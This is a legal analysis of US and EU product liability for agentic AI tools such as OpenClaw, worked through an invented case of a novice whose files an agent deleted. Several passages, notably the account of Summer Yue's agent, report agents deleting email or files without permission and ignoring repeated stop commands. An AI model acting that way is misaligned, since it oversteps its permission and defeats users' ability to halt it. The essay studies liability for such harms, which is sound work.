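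But even when a tool has to be dangerous to work, that doesn't justify every danger it poses. In *Osorio v. One World Techs., Inc* (2011), a man injured by a bench saw argued that the manufacturer should have used a mechanism that retracts the blade when it touches flesh. An inventor had shown the company that technology in 2000. The federal appeals court upheld the verdict in the man's favor because the jury could weigh the benefits of the safer design against its drawbacks.

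The argument about purpose is also stronger against removing a power than against changing a default. An expert who wants commands to run without prompts can turn that setting on and knowingly accept the risk. The developer loses some convenience on the first day, and perhaps some users who give up before finding the setting. These losses are real, but a jury may find them small compared with the loss of a novice's files.

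### Strict liability or negligence

If courts reject strict liability for AI makers, as Ryan Calo expects, claimants will have to show that a company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Axios notes that this is harder to prove while people are still working out what reasonable AI safety practice is. But Calo thinks negligence law can still encourage better precautions, as it has in computer security.

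*Liability Frameworks for Agentic AI Systems*, a 2026 conference paper that uses OpenClaw as its example, treats existing rules as inadequate for agents that misunderstand what a user wants. It proposes strict liability for the most capable agents and mandatory logs of their actions. Because these are proposals for new law, Calo's prediction is the safer guide to a claim brought now.

If he is right, design claims would be weakened less than one might expect. Even under the newer Restatement, a claimant must show that a reasonable alternative existed, and *Uloth* shows that evidence of such an alternative can also establish negligence. The practical difference lies in what the developer knew or should have known, so earlier reports of mistaken deletion would matter more, as would a decision to leave an existing safeguard switched off.

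A claimant may not need to explain why the AI model made its mistake. Anat Lior told Axios that if an autonomous car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that fact alone. The inference is less obvious when an agent deletes files after an ambiguous request, because the user's wording may be partly to blame. The woman's claim is stronger if she relies on the lack of a recycle bin, since the developer could foresee that an agent would sometimes delete the wrong file, whatever the reason.

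## Decide whether the users were still experts

A developer accused of failing to warn users may raise what American law calls the sophisticated-user defence, under which a maker need not warn people in a trade where the risk is already known. The defence fits an expert-only notice well at release, when programmers are the main users, but it weakens as easier installers and hosting companies bring in people from outside the trade. Even if the defence succeeds, the developer can normally still be sued for a design defect.

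### Whose knowledge counts, and when

The defence grew out of section 388 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. A supplier of a dangerous object is liable for physical harm if it fails to take reasonable care to warn users and "has no reason to believe" that they will realise the danger. A supplier whose customers have special experience may have reason to believe that they will realise it.

The leading case is the Supreme Court of California's *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008). William Johnson was an air-conditioning technician with a year of specialist study and the highest federal certificate for handling refrigerants. In 2002 he applied heat to pipes on a unit American Standard made in 1965. Heat can turn leftover refrigerant into phosgene, a poisonous gas, and Johnson said it had scarred his lungs. He had received safety sheets with the refrigerant he bought, but said he hadn't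 understood that he should avoid heating it.

Johnson lost. The court asked what people with his training knew or should have known, because a maker cannot find out which technicians skipped the manual or forgot their training. Technicians had generally known about the gas since as early as 1931. The court also feared that people would stop reading warnings if makers had to warn them about dangers they already knew.

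The court measured this knowledge at the time of the injury, not when the maker built the product. For agent tools, this timing rule can help either side. A risk of file loss that few programmers understood in November 2025 may be common knowledge among them a year later, and the developer then has less need to warn them. But the court also referred to what "the expected user population" generally knows, and that population may have changed in the same year. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) describes people without technical skills, including students and office workers, as a growing part of OpenClaw's community.

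Under the Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 1244. Affirmative Defense* (2023), a defendant using this defence must prove that the claimant knew or should have known of the risk because of "position, training, experience, knowledge, or skill". The woman in the invented case has no relevant training or experience, so the developer would need another argument. It could borrow one from *Johnson*, where the court reasoned that people who present themselves as trained are claiming to have the matching knowledge. She arguably presented herself as an expert by clicking past an expert-only notice.

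That argument is weak. Johnson had passed a five-part exam, and his certificate allowed him to buy refrigerant for large commercial systems. A click doesn't test knowledge, and users of agent tools have no common training from which a court could infer what they know. The woman also paid a company to install the tool for her, which does not suggest expertise.

People with practical experience less clearly count as experts. In *Bjoin v. J-M Manufacturing Company, Inc* (2025), a man with lung cancer had cut asbestos pipe with a power saw in the 1980s. The jury found that he was a sophisticated user throughout. He argued on appeal that he had been an ordinary labourer until he incorporated his own business in 1984. The court upheld the verdict, largely because he had not addressed evidence that he was already supervising work before then. The decision therefore gives little guidance on what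 a labourer should know.

In another California case, the owner of a car repair shop developed a cancer caused by asbestos. A jury awarded him and his wife about $10.7 million and put 60 percent of the fault on the brake-lining maker Pneumo Abex, according to Justia's *California Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries*. The trial judge had ruled out the sophisticated-user defence, but the appeal court found enough evidence to support it, according to the law firm Goldberg Segalla. By the same reasoning, a freelance web designer who runs an agent tool might count as sophisticated without formal qualifications.

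The defence varies by state. California allows it against both negligence and strict liability claims over warnings. *Johnson* cites federal decisions from Michigan and New Jersey that limited it to negligence claims, on the view that a strictly liable seller must warn all foreseeable users.

### Relying on a hosting company to warn its customers

A hosting company may be an expert even if its customers are not. The California Supreme Court's *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016) sets out when a supplier can rely on such an intermediary to warn its customers.

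Special Electric arranged sales of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, to Johns-Manville, the largest American manufacturer of asbestos products. William Webb, a warehouseman and truck driver, handled dusty Johns-Manville pipes that had no warning label, and he later developed a fatal cancer. Special Electric argued that it did not need to warn a company that knew so much about asbestos.

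The court upheld the jury's verdict against Special Electric. A supplier that claims it relied on an intermediary to warn others must prove that it actually and reasonably did so. It must also prove that it adequately warned the intermediary, or knew that the intermediary was or should have been aware of the specific danger. Johns-Manville knew about asbestos in general, but nothing established that it knew how much worse crocidolite was. A Special Electric salesperson had told customers that crocidolite was safer than other types. There was also no evidence that Special Electric had relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone.

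Courts decide whether a supplier reasonably relied on an intermediary by considering how serious the risk is, how likely the intermediary is to pass on the warning, and whether the supplier could have warned the final users itself. The court gave the example of a ski-binding maker that had told a rental shop about a problem with certain boots. The maker was not liable because it had no practical way to reach each skier and the shop had its own duty to warn them.

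The developer in the invented case would find this hard to match. It released code that anyone could download, and it can't have relied on the hosting company to warn users if it had never heard of that company. If it did know of the company, it would have to explain why it expected a business that sells to beginners to tell them the tool was dangerous. The court recognised that an intermediary may hold back a warning that makes its product less attractive. It also held that a supplier cannot ignore known facts suggesting that warnings may not get through. OpenClaw's developers would have to explain the "--accept-risk" option, which they built to let a script skip the warning.

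The developer could also have warned the woman directly. An asbestos supplier cannot label fibres that someone else will mix into a pipe, but an agent tool arrives as a working program that exchanges messages with its user. The developer could have used the agent's first message to warn that it may delete files by mistake. A host could remove that message, but a developer who had included it would have a much better case.

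Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye agreed with the result in *Webb* but favored a stricter rule. She thought a supplier should be excused from warning a direct buyer only if it knows the buyer is aware of the danger, since giving that warning is almost no burden. She added that information technology may now help even suppliers of raw materials reach the people at risk.

### The drug-warning rule and its exceptions

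Makers of prescription drugs have the best-known version of this defence. They can usually warn only the doctor, because the doctor weighs the risks for each patient and the patient cannot get the drug without a prescription. Courts have made exceptions when one of those conditions no longer held.

In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a 39-year-old man took an oral polio vaccine at a mass clinic in Montana and became paralysed. The risk was about one in a million, but at his age the risk of catching polio without the vaccine was similarly small, so he had a real choice. Nobody at the clinic told him this. The vaccine was officially a prescription drug, but the clinic gave it to everyone who came, without a doctor assessing each person. The federal appeals court therefore held that Wyeth had to warn people itself or oblige the buyer to do so.

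*Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999) concerned Norplant, a contraceptive that doctors implanted in the arm. Wyeth had advertised it directly to women without mentioning that removal could be painful and leave scars. New Jersey's highest court held that a company that advertises to patients cannot rely only on a warning to their doctors. If the company followed federal advertising rules, a court would presume that its warning to patients was adequate, but a patient could still prove otherwise. Few other states have followed this ruling, and the Texas Supreme Court declined to do so in *Centocor v. Hamilton* (2012).

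A maker's sales methods can also weaken a warning that does reach the doctor. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis* (1973), the Supreme Court of California held that a jury could find that a company's promotion of an antibiotic was heavy enough to cancel out the printed warnings.

A one-click hosting service resembles the mass clinic more than a doctor's office. Every customer gets nearly the same installation, and nobody asks what is on their computer or whether they have backups. A consultant who examined a customer's files, chose the agent's permissions and explained the risks would be closer to a doctor. OpenClaw's advice to ask someone experienced for help would suit that kind of service, but the developer couldn't assume that every installer provided it.

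The advertising exception depends on who did the advertising. In February 2026, AI.com ran a vague Super Bowl commercial, and its founder, Kris Marszalek, promoted the company's version of OpenClaw as easy to use "without any technical skills". Willison (2026), in *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*, noted that visitors to the site could only reserve a username at that point. OpenClaw's developers had not made Marszalek's promise, so it is weak evidence against them under *Perez*. Their own announcement of version 2.0, which gives the example of an agent watching a parent's inbox for homework, is much stronger evidence.

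### "For professional use only"

Some manufacturers print a version of the expert-only notice on their labels. Courts have ruled both for and against them, depending mainly on who could obtain the product and what else was on the label.

The best case for claimants is the Fourth Circuit's *Barnes v. Litton Industrial Products, Inc* (1977), a federal appeal from Virginia. Three prisoners went blind after drinking "burning alcohol", a fuel used in the prison's dental laboratory. The label had the words "For Professional Dental Use Only" and a warning about flames, but nothing about drinking it. Two of the prisoners worked as dental assistants. A dentist had burned some of the fuel in front of them and wrongly told them its blue flame meant it was safe to drink.

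Litton, the distributor, had made a real effort to limit its sales to professionals, who accounted for 99.9 percent of sales at its Richmond branch. But two of three outsiders who later tried to buy the alcohol succeeded. In *Barnes v. Litton Indus. Products* (1976), the trial judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ruled for Litton. He thought drinking the fuel was so remote from its purpose that Litton could not have foreseen it.

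The appeals court disagreed and sent the warning claim to trial. A jury could find that Litton knew untrained people, including maintenance workers, would have access to a dental laboratory, and that the word "alcohol" might tempt them. The court did not find Litton liable, but the professional-use label didn't end the case, even though Litton controlled its sales far more tightly than a developer who lets anyone download a program.

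A New York appeals court reached the opposite result in *Sabbatino v. Rosin & Sons Hardware & Paint, Inc.* (1998). Anthony Sabbatino, who was not a plumber, bought an acid drain cleaner marked "for professional use only" after a shop assistant recommended it. It erupted from his kitchen sink and burned him. He had not covered the drain with an upturned dishpan or bucket after pouring, as the label instructed.

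Federal labelling law barred Sabbatino's claim that the warning was inadequate, and the court blamed the accident on his failure to cover the drain. It also rejected his claim against the shop, because he had read the label and was "in the best position to know that he was not a professional plumber". This reasoning would probably help a developer with an expert-only notice.

But the court pointed out that Sabbatino had an instruction that would have prevented his injury. OpenClaw's blunter warning of January 2026 recommended some precautions but did not tell users that the agent might delete files by mistake. The court was also addressing a buyer who wanted the seller to protect him from himself. Its reasoning does not help the developer against the shop in the invented case, which never bought the tool or read the warning.

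Bradley Hoffman, the injured man in *Hoffman v. Hercules Chem Co Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2004), was one of the product's intended users. He had been a plumber for about 18 years. The label on his drain cleaner, Clobber, reserved it for "emergency use by PROFESSIONALS" on blocked pipes and recommended a milder product for slow ones. Hoffman used Clobber on a slow drain in an unventilated basement, poured at least twice the recommended first dose and suffered a brain injury after inhaling the fumes.

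The judge ruled for the maker without a trial. The label had warned of permanent lung damage and told users to provide ventilation, and Hoffman had read it. The judge did not think another line about brain damage would have changed what Hoffman did. The word "PROFESSIONALS" mattered little compared with these specific instructions. A developer could copy the label's most helpful feature by directing novices to a safer tool for the same job.

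### Lawn darts and small magnets

Regulators have also dealt with products that reached people other than the intended users named on the label. Lawn darts were heavy, metal-tipped darts that players threw at a ring on the grass. In 1970, American regulators banned them as toys but allowed them as a game for adults, as long as sellers put a warning on the package and kept them out of toy shops and toy departments.

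Over about eight years, emergency rooms treated roughly 6,100 people for lawn-dart injuries. About 81 percent were 15 or younger, and half were 10 or younger. In 1987 a dart killed seven-year-old Michelle Snow in California. Her father had bought a set of several games for the volleyball equipment, and the darts had been sitting in the garage. After he campaigned for a ban, the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) prohibited the sale of lawn darts from December 1988, by which time they had killed three children.

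Small, powerful magnets became popular in 2009 as a desk toy for adults, sold under names such as Buckyballs. If a child swallows two or more, they can pull together through the walls of the bowel and tear the bowel. The company that sold Buckyballs first labelled them for ages 13 and up. In 2010 it recalled about 175,000 sets and changed the label to tell buyers to keep the magnets away from all children. The CPSC still estimated 1,700 emergency-room visits for swallowed magnets from these sets between 2009 and 2011.

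The warnings had predictable weaknesses. Loose magnets were soon separated from the labelled box, younger children found them, and teenagers put them in their mouths to imitate piercings. The CPSC took legal action against sellers in 2012 and restricted the magnets' strength in 2014, but a federal appeals court struck down the restriction in 2016 because the agency had not properly justified the rule's costs and benefits. Researchers at Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio found that poison-centre cases fell by a third while the sets were largely off the market, then rose by 444 percent after they returned. These figures include other kinds of magnets, but the pattern suggests that removing the product prevented more injuries than relabelling it.

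In 2022 the CPSC adopted a new rule requiring loose magnets in products for amusement or jewellery to be either too large to swallow or too weak to injure someone who swallows them. The rule exempts magnets that sellers supply solely to professionals, researchers, teachers and industry for their work. A seller who wants the exemption therefore has to control who gets the magnets, and cannot rely on printing "professional" on the box.

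Both products maimed or killed children, so regulators had stronger reasons to act than they would over deleted files. The comparison is most useful for judging foreseeability, because the people hurt often had not bought the product or read its label. The same can happen when someone follows OpenClaw's suggestion to share an agent with the family.

### The duty to warn after release

Suppose a developer's notice was adequate when nearly all the users were programmers. Under section 10 of the newer Restatement, a commercial seller may have to warn again later, even if the product was not defective when it was first sold. The duty arises if a reasonable seller would give a warning because:

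- it knows or should know that the product poses a substantial risk to people or property;
- it can identify the people at risk and reasonably assume that they don't know about the danger;
- a warning can reach them and they can act on it;
- the risk is great enough to justify the cost of warning them.

States differ on whether manufacturers have a duty to warn about dangers they discover after a sale, and on how far that duty goes. New York's highest court held in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998) that a manufacturer may have this duty, because it is in the best position to follow how people use and adapt its products. In that case, a 17-year-old lost his hand and lower arm in a commercial meat grinder after his employer removed the safety guard. The manufacturer had learned that many buyers were removing the guard and had begun putting warnings on new machines.

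News that novices are installing an agent tool can matter in the same way. A rise in downloads alone probably would not be enough, but a developer has much better reason to act if beginners keep asking how to recover deleted files, or if companies openly sell the tool to people with no technical skills. A claimant could plausibly argue that OpenClaw's developer had such reason by March 2026, when the Chinese authorities cited unauthorised deletion among their reasons for restricting the tool and businesses were already selling it to beginners.

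The developer of an agent tool can usually deliver a late warning cheaply. The manufacturer of an old meat grinder has to trace its owners, but a developer can display a message with the next update or have the agent send one. Rewriting the setup wizard is less useful, because people who have already completed it won't normally see the new text. Open-source developers may have more trouble reaching users, because they may have no list of them and a hosting company may delay updates or run an altered copy.

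Section 10 covers only commercial sellers. Steinberger probably wasn't one, and the foundation might not be one either. Neither would normally have to recall the software, because section 11 generally imposes liability for failing to recall a product only if the government ordered a recall or the seller began one and carried it out carelessly.

### The cost of a changing audience

A change in who uses a tool also affects whether a safer default is worth the burden. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the federal judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by the size of that harm. American courts and scholars still use this comparison to think about negligence.

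Suppose an agent tool has 10,000 users. An expert has a 0.1 percent chance each year of losing $5,000 through the agent's mistakes, and anyone else has a 2 percent chance. The expected yearly loss is $5 for an expert and $100 for anyone else. If *s* is the share of experts, the total expected loss in dollars is:

10,000 × (5*s* + 100(1 − *s*)) = 1,000,000 − 950,000*s*

A safer default would prevent 80 percent of these losses and cost $200,000 a year, including the inconvenience to users. It pays for itself when the expected loss is above $250,000 a year, which happens once fewer than about 79 percent of users are experts.

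| Share of experts | Expected yearly loss | Loss prevented by the safer default | Gain or loss after its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $97,500 | $78,000 | −$122,000 |
| 79% | $249,500 | $199,600 | −$400 |
| 50% | $525,000 | $420,000 | +$220,000 |
| 30% | $715,000 | $572,000 | +$372,000 |

If 95 percent of users are experts, a developer could reasonably decide against the change on these figures. If only 30 percent are experts, the same decision would look careless, even though the code and the notice are the same. Even in the first row, the 500 novices account for just over half of the expected loss.

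The result depends on the assumptions. If the $200,000 is a one-off cost, the default pays for itself within three years even when 95 percent of users are experts. If the cost is $200,000 a year regardless of the number of users, the default is worth it at that share of experts once the tool has about 26,000 users. Part of the cost would probably grow with the number of users, though, because every expert has to change the setting or put up with it. The calculation also leaves out losses to bystanders, and a single loss like the shop's $40,000 would add more than 40 percent to the total in the first row.

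In a real dispute, the share of users who were experts would be the hardest number to find. *Who is OpenClaw for?* gives one reason to doubt that it was very high. Its writer, a software engineer, thinks OpenClaw adds little for engineers who already use tools such as Claude Code, and attributes most of the excitement to people with only some technical skill. This is one person's impression. A survey could also mislead, because people with some technical skill might describe themselves as experts. A hosting company's support records would be better evidence.

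### Whether expertise protects

The calculation assumes that experts are 20 times less likely to suffer a loss. An incident in February 2026 gives some reason to question that. Summer Yue works at Meta on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. She asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest what to archive or delete from her inbox. She told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting her email anyway.

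Willison reproduces Yue's account and a screenshot of her conversation with the agent. Yue told the agent to stop several times from her phone, the last time in capital letters, but it kept issuing commands to clear out old messages until she ran to the computer and stopped it. She explained that the same routine had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software condenses earlier parts of a conversation to fit the model's limited working memory. This lost her instruction to wait.

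Yue tested the agent on unimportant data first and told it to ask before acting, as many experts would recommend. Neither precaution protected her from a fault that appeared only with a larger inbox. Under *Johnson*, a court would ask whether people with her training generally knew by then that compaction could erase a safety instruction. Knowing about AI risks in general might not be enough, just as Johns-Manville's knowledge of asbestos did not prove that it understood crocidolite. After Yue's account spread, a developer could more easily argue that later expert users should have known about the risk.

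One incident cannot show how often experts lose data. Yue's skill may have limited the damage, because she recognised the problem within minutes and knew which machine to reach. A novice might have kept sending messages from a phone. Experts are also more likely to keep backups and restrict the agent's permissions before they start.

But some mistakes depend mainly on how the agent interprets a request. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that is asked to organise old emails and takes this as permission to delete them. In another example, a user asks the agent to back up a database and clear out expired logs, and it deletes current logs as well. The second request is one a professional would make. Zheng and colleagues also cite an audit of Clawdbot, as OpenClaw was then called, that found a safety rate of 58.9 percent overall and zero when the user's intentions were ambiguous. Experts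 may write clearer requests than novices, but they also give agents larger and more complicated jobs.

If an expert's yearly chance of loss were 0.5 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the expected loss among 10,000 experts would be $250,000 a year. The safer default would then cover its cost even if every user were an expert.

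## Apply the European product liability rules

The sophisticated-user defence has no direct equivalent in the European Union's product liability law. A user's expertise matters only as one factor in deciding whether a product is defective, or as a reason to reduce a careless claimant's compensation. The current law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), imposes strict liability for defective products, expressly includes software, and overrides contract terms that exclude that liability. It does not cover open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so the first dispute will often be over whether the supplier was acting commercially.

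### When and where the rules apply

The directive originally covered products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continued to cover products placed on the market before that date. Neither covered a product placed on the market on 9 December itself. In May 2026 the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed the gap by changing Article 2(1) to "after 8 December 2026".

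The applicable directive depends on when the product reached the market, not when the harm occurred. Under Article 21 of the new directive, the 1985 directive still governs older products. That older directive left it disputed whether software was a product, and it did not list lost data as a type of damage.

This is awkward for a tool like OpenClaw, which came out in 2025 and changes constantly. Under recital 40, an update that substantially modifies a product counts as a new supply. If safety rules set no threshold for substantial modification, Article 4(18) requires that the update change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and that it create a new or greater hazard. A bug fix would not qualify, but a release that let the agent make payments for the first time might. To keep the invented case simple, we assume that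 the woman lives in the EU and that the hosting company launched its service in January 2027.

Member states must turn the product liability directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from about August, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026).

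| Progress | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law passed | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law by August 2026 | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps by August 2026 | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress by August 2026 | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

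Some of the states in the lower rows may have acted since. Austria accepted comments on a draft until 12 November, but its parliament still had no government bill on 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

If the woman lives in a state that misses the deadline, she cannot rely on the directive against a private company. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and she may be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay, but neither is as good as a national statute that explicitly covers software.

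Article 3 forbids member states from giving more or less protection than the directive does, unless the directive allows it. Denmark's draft law may conflict with this article because it keeps a separate rule for distributors. Under that rule, a distributor would have to prove that it was not at fault once the claimant had proved the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. This would matter to a company that only distributes an agent tool.

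### Software as a product

Article 4(1) includes software in the definition of a product, whereas American courts still disagree about whether software is one. Recital 13 adds that the definition applies whether the program runs on the customer's computer or on a company's servers. Recitals are numbered explanations before the articles that guide courts but are not binding.

The same recital excludes information, including "the mere source code of software". A developer who publishes code might rely on those words, as an American defendant might compare code to a book. That argument is hard to sustain for a tool with a one-line installer, because the user runs a working program and the harm comes from running it.

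The AI model behind the agent may count as part of the product. Article 4(3) describes a "related service" as a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions, and an agent tool can do very little without a model. The tool's manufacturer is liable for such a component only if it was within the manufacturer's control. Under recital 18, merely making a connection possible or recommending certain brands does not count as control.

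A developer who lets users connect whichever model they like could therefore argue that it was not responsible for a faulty model. A hosting company that includes one model in its subscription has chosen the component, so it would find that argument much harder to make. The same distinction applies between add-ons that users find themselves and those that come with the service.

### The open-source exclusion

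The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course ..." (Article 2(2)). Recital 14 describes free and open-source software as software whose licence lets anyone run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve it.

An experts-only clause in the licence would put the exclusion at risk, because novices would no longer be free to run the program. A hobbyist who added one would still have a defence under Article 11(1)(a), which protects a manufacturer that never placed the product on the market, because only commercial supply counts as doing so. A developer with some commercial activity might not have this defence, so losing the exclusion would matter more.

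Charging nothing does not make a supply non-commercial. Article 4(7) covers commercial supply "whether in return for payment or free of charge", and recital 26 gives the example of products handed out in a sponsoring campaign. Recital 14 has more specific guidance for open-source software:

- Writing or contributing code does not count as making it available on the market.
- Putting the software on an open repository does not count either, unless this happens in the course of a commercial activity.
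- Supply by a non-profit organisation is in principle not commercial, with the same exception.
- Supply is commercial if the supplier charges a price, or takes personal data and uses it for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

The last point could apply to a tool that looks free. If an agent sends its developer crash reports that contain personal data, and the developer uses them only to close security holes, the supply can remain non-commercial. If the developer also uses customers' conversations to train a model or sell advertising, it is supplying the tool in exchange for data instead of money, so the supply can count as commercial.

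The guidance on repositories and non-profits is partly circular because each rule has an exception for commercial activity. The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, is more helpful. Under its recitals, making a profit from technical support or using the software as a platform to earn money from other services is a sign of commercial activity, but financial support from manufacturers does not by itself make an open-source project commercial. A court could apply these tests to a liability claim but would not have to.

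### Companies that build free code into their own product

Under Recital 15, a company that sells a product containing non-commercial open-source software can be liable for defects in that software. The software's original developer cannot be liable for them, because the developer never placed the software on the market.

The hosting company in the invented case might deny that it is a manufacturer. The directive does not cover services as such, and the company could argue that it only installs someone else's program for a fee. This argument is weak if the agent runs on the company's servers under its brand. Article 4(10) treats people as manufacturers if they present themselves as the manufacturer by putting their name or trademark on a product.

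If the company only placed an unaltered copy on the woman's own computer, it would look more like a distributor. Under Article 8(3), she could ask it to name a manufacturer, importer or similar party in the EU, or its own supplier. As a distributor, it would become liable if it failed to do so within a month and nobody could identify a responsible party in the EU. If the company was the first to supply an American program commercially in the EU, she might also argue that it is an importer, which has the same liability as a manufacturer.

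### Whether the tool is defective

Under Article 7(1), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Recital 30 refers to the expectations of the public at large, not those of the particular user. Unlike in most American states, the woman would not have to describe a reasonable alternative design, but pointing to an obvious one, such as a recycle bin, would help her. Under Article 7(3), releasing a better version later does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective.

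A court has to consider all the circumstances, including the product's labelling and instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use, and "the specific needs of the group of users" for whom it is intended. A developer would rely on the label and the intended group, and might compare an agent for programmers to an industrial saw, which nobody expects to be safe for untrained people at home.

That is a reasonable argument for a tool still used only by professionals. But courts have used the needs of intended users to demand more safety. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice set a particularly high standard for pacemakers because the patients were so vulnerable. Article 7 doesn't prevent a court from using the same factor to lower the level of safety it expects, although the word "needs" fits that use less well.

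The rule on foreseeable use favours the woman. Under recital 46, foreseeable use includes the use described in the manufacturer's information, ordinary use as determined by the product's design, and any use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". An expert-only notice affects only the first of these. If a tool installs in one click and takes instructions in everyday language, use by beginners is predictable.

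Recital 31 comes closest to a rule on expert-only notices. Under it, warnings and other information "cannot be considered sufficient to make an otherwise defective product safe", so a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", for example when a machine operator loses concentration, as well as the behaviour of groups such as children.

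The word "otherwise" means that warnings still have some influence. A developer could argue that an agent's power to delete files is an unavoidable danger, like a kitchen knife's sharpness, and does not make the agent defective. But the woman's complaint is that the agent permanently deleted the wrong files without asking. Recital 32 also supports her, since a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. A notice about who should use the tool would probably do little to defeat her claim. An instruction that reliably prevented the loss, placed where she would see it, would be a better defence.

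A developer's responsibility can continue after release. Under Article 4(5), a product stays within the manufacturer's control while the manufacturer can supply updates. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product reached the market. Article 11(2) removes that defence if the defect was caused by software within the manufacturer's control or by the lack of an update needed for safety.

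#### Foreseeable misuse in the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI systems, has a similar concept called "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Article 3(13) defines it as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The intended purpose depends on the provider's advertising as well as its instructions, so an expert-only notice would not by itself determine the purpose of a tool that the provider also advertises to beginners.

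Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of such misuse. Article 9(5) requires them first to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then to add controls for the remaining risks, and finally to inform users. Providers must also consider how much technical knowledge to expect from users.

These duties would rarely help the woman directly. The high-risk category mostly covers areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and does not normally include an agent that tidies someone's files at home. An amendment has also delayed the duties until December 2027 at the earliest. A claimant could still cite Article 9(5) as evidence of what careful developers do, but a court would not have to follow it.

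### Evidence and presumptions

Someone whose files have disappeared usually cannot find out what happened inside the agent. Under Article 9, a claimant who shows that a claim is plausible can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, if disclosure is necessary and proportionate. Recital 42 extends this to documents the defendant has to compile from its records. The woman could ask the hosting company for its installation logs, the settings it chose and earlier complaints about deleted files. The company could in turn ask for the messages she sent to the agent.

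She has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link, but Article 10 helps her with the last two. A court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose evidence as required.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. Recital 46 gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes.

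Article 10(4) provides a further presumption for complex cases. It applies if, even after disclosure, the claimant has excessive difficulty proving the defect or the causal link but shows that the defect or link is likely. Recital 48 lists machine learning as a source of such difficulty and does not require the claimant to explain how the AI system works. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions.

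A mistaken deletion is less clear-cut than an exploding bottle. If the woman's request was ambiguous, the company will say the agent did what she asked. She would therefore do better to rely on Article 10(4). Its threshold may vary by country, because Reed Smith found wording less demanding than "excessive difficulties" in the Finnish and Swedish drafts. Showing a breach of cybersecurity rules would not help her much, since nobody hacked her agent.

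Article 11(1)(e) protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The law firm Covington (2025) lists nine states that intend to keep this defence, including Germany and the Netherlands, while Finland's draft leaves it out. The defence would be of little use here, because the Chinese authorities were already citing unauthorised deletion as a danger of OpenClaw by March 2026.

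### Liability exclusions and the user's own fault

Article 15 prevents contract terms from limiting or excluding liability to an injured person under the directive. Where the directive applies, the exclusion in the MIT licence therefore has no effect on the claim. A $100 cap in the hosting company's terms or a tick-box for accepting every risk would also fail.

Companies can still agree among themselves who finally pays, without reducing what the injured person can claim. Article 12(2) lets a small or very small software maker agree with a manufacturer using its component that the manufacturer will not seek repayment of the damages. Germany and Slovakia left this rule out of their drafts, and the German government considered it unnecessary because ordinary contract law already allows such agreements.

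An expert-only notice can still reduce the user's compensation. Under Article 13(2), a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of someone who carelessly fails to install an update that would have prevented the damage. The hosting company would argue that a novice who clicked past a clear notice was just as careless. That argument would be weak if the company had advertised the service to beginners. The company would also need to show that ignoring the notice contributed to this loss.

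### What damage counts

Article 6 limits the claim to certain types of damage. Only a natural person can be an injured person under Article 5, so a company cannot claim for its own losses.

| Loss caused by an agent | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm | Yes | Article 6(1)(a) |
| Damage to a laptop used at home and for work | Yes | Article 6(1)(b) excludes only property used exclusively for professional purposes |
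| Cost of restoring deleted private files | Yes | Article 6(1)(c) and recital 20 |
| Deleted files used partly for work | No | Recital 22 |
| A shop's corrupted booking records | No | They are professional data |
| Lost sales without any other damage | No | Recital 24 treats this as pure economic loss |
| A leak of private messages | Not by itself | Recitals 20 and 24 leave this to other law, such as data protection |

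The woman can claim the $8,000 if the files were private. Article 6 sets no minimum amount. Januschewsky notes that claimants previously had to bear the first 500 euros of property damage themselves. If some of the files belonged to a small business she runs from home, she would probably lose that part of the claim, though the laptop that held them would be covered.

She would have no material loss if she could restore the files from a free backup. If they are permanently lost, she may still receive little compensation, because family photographs have little market value. Whether she can be compensated for the distress of losing them depends on national law.

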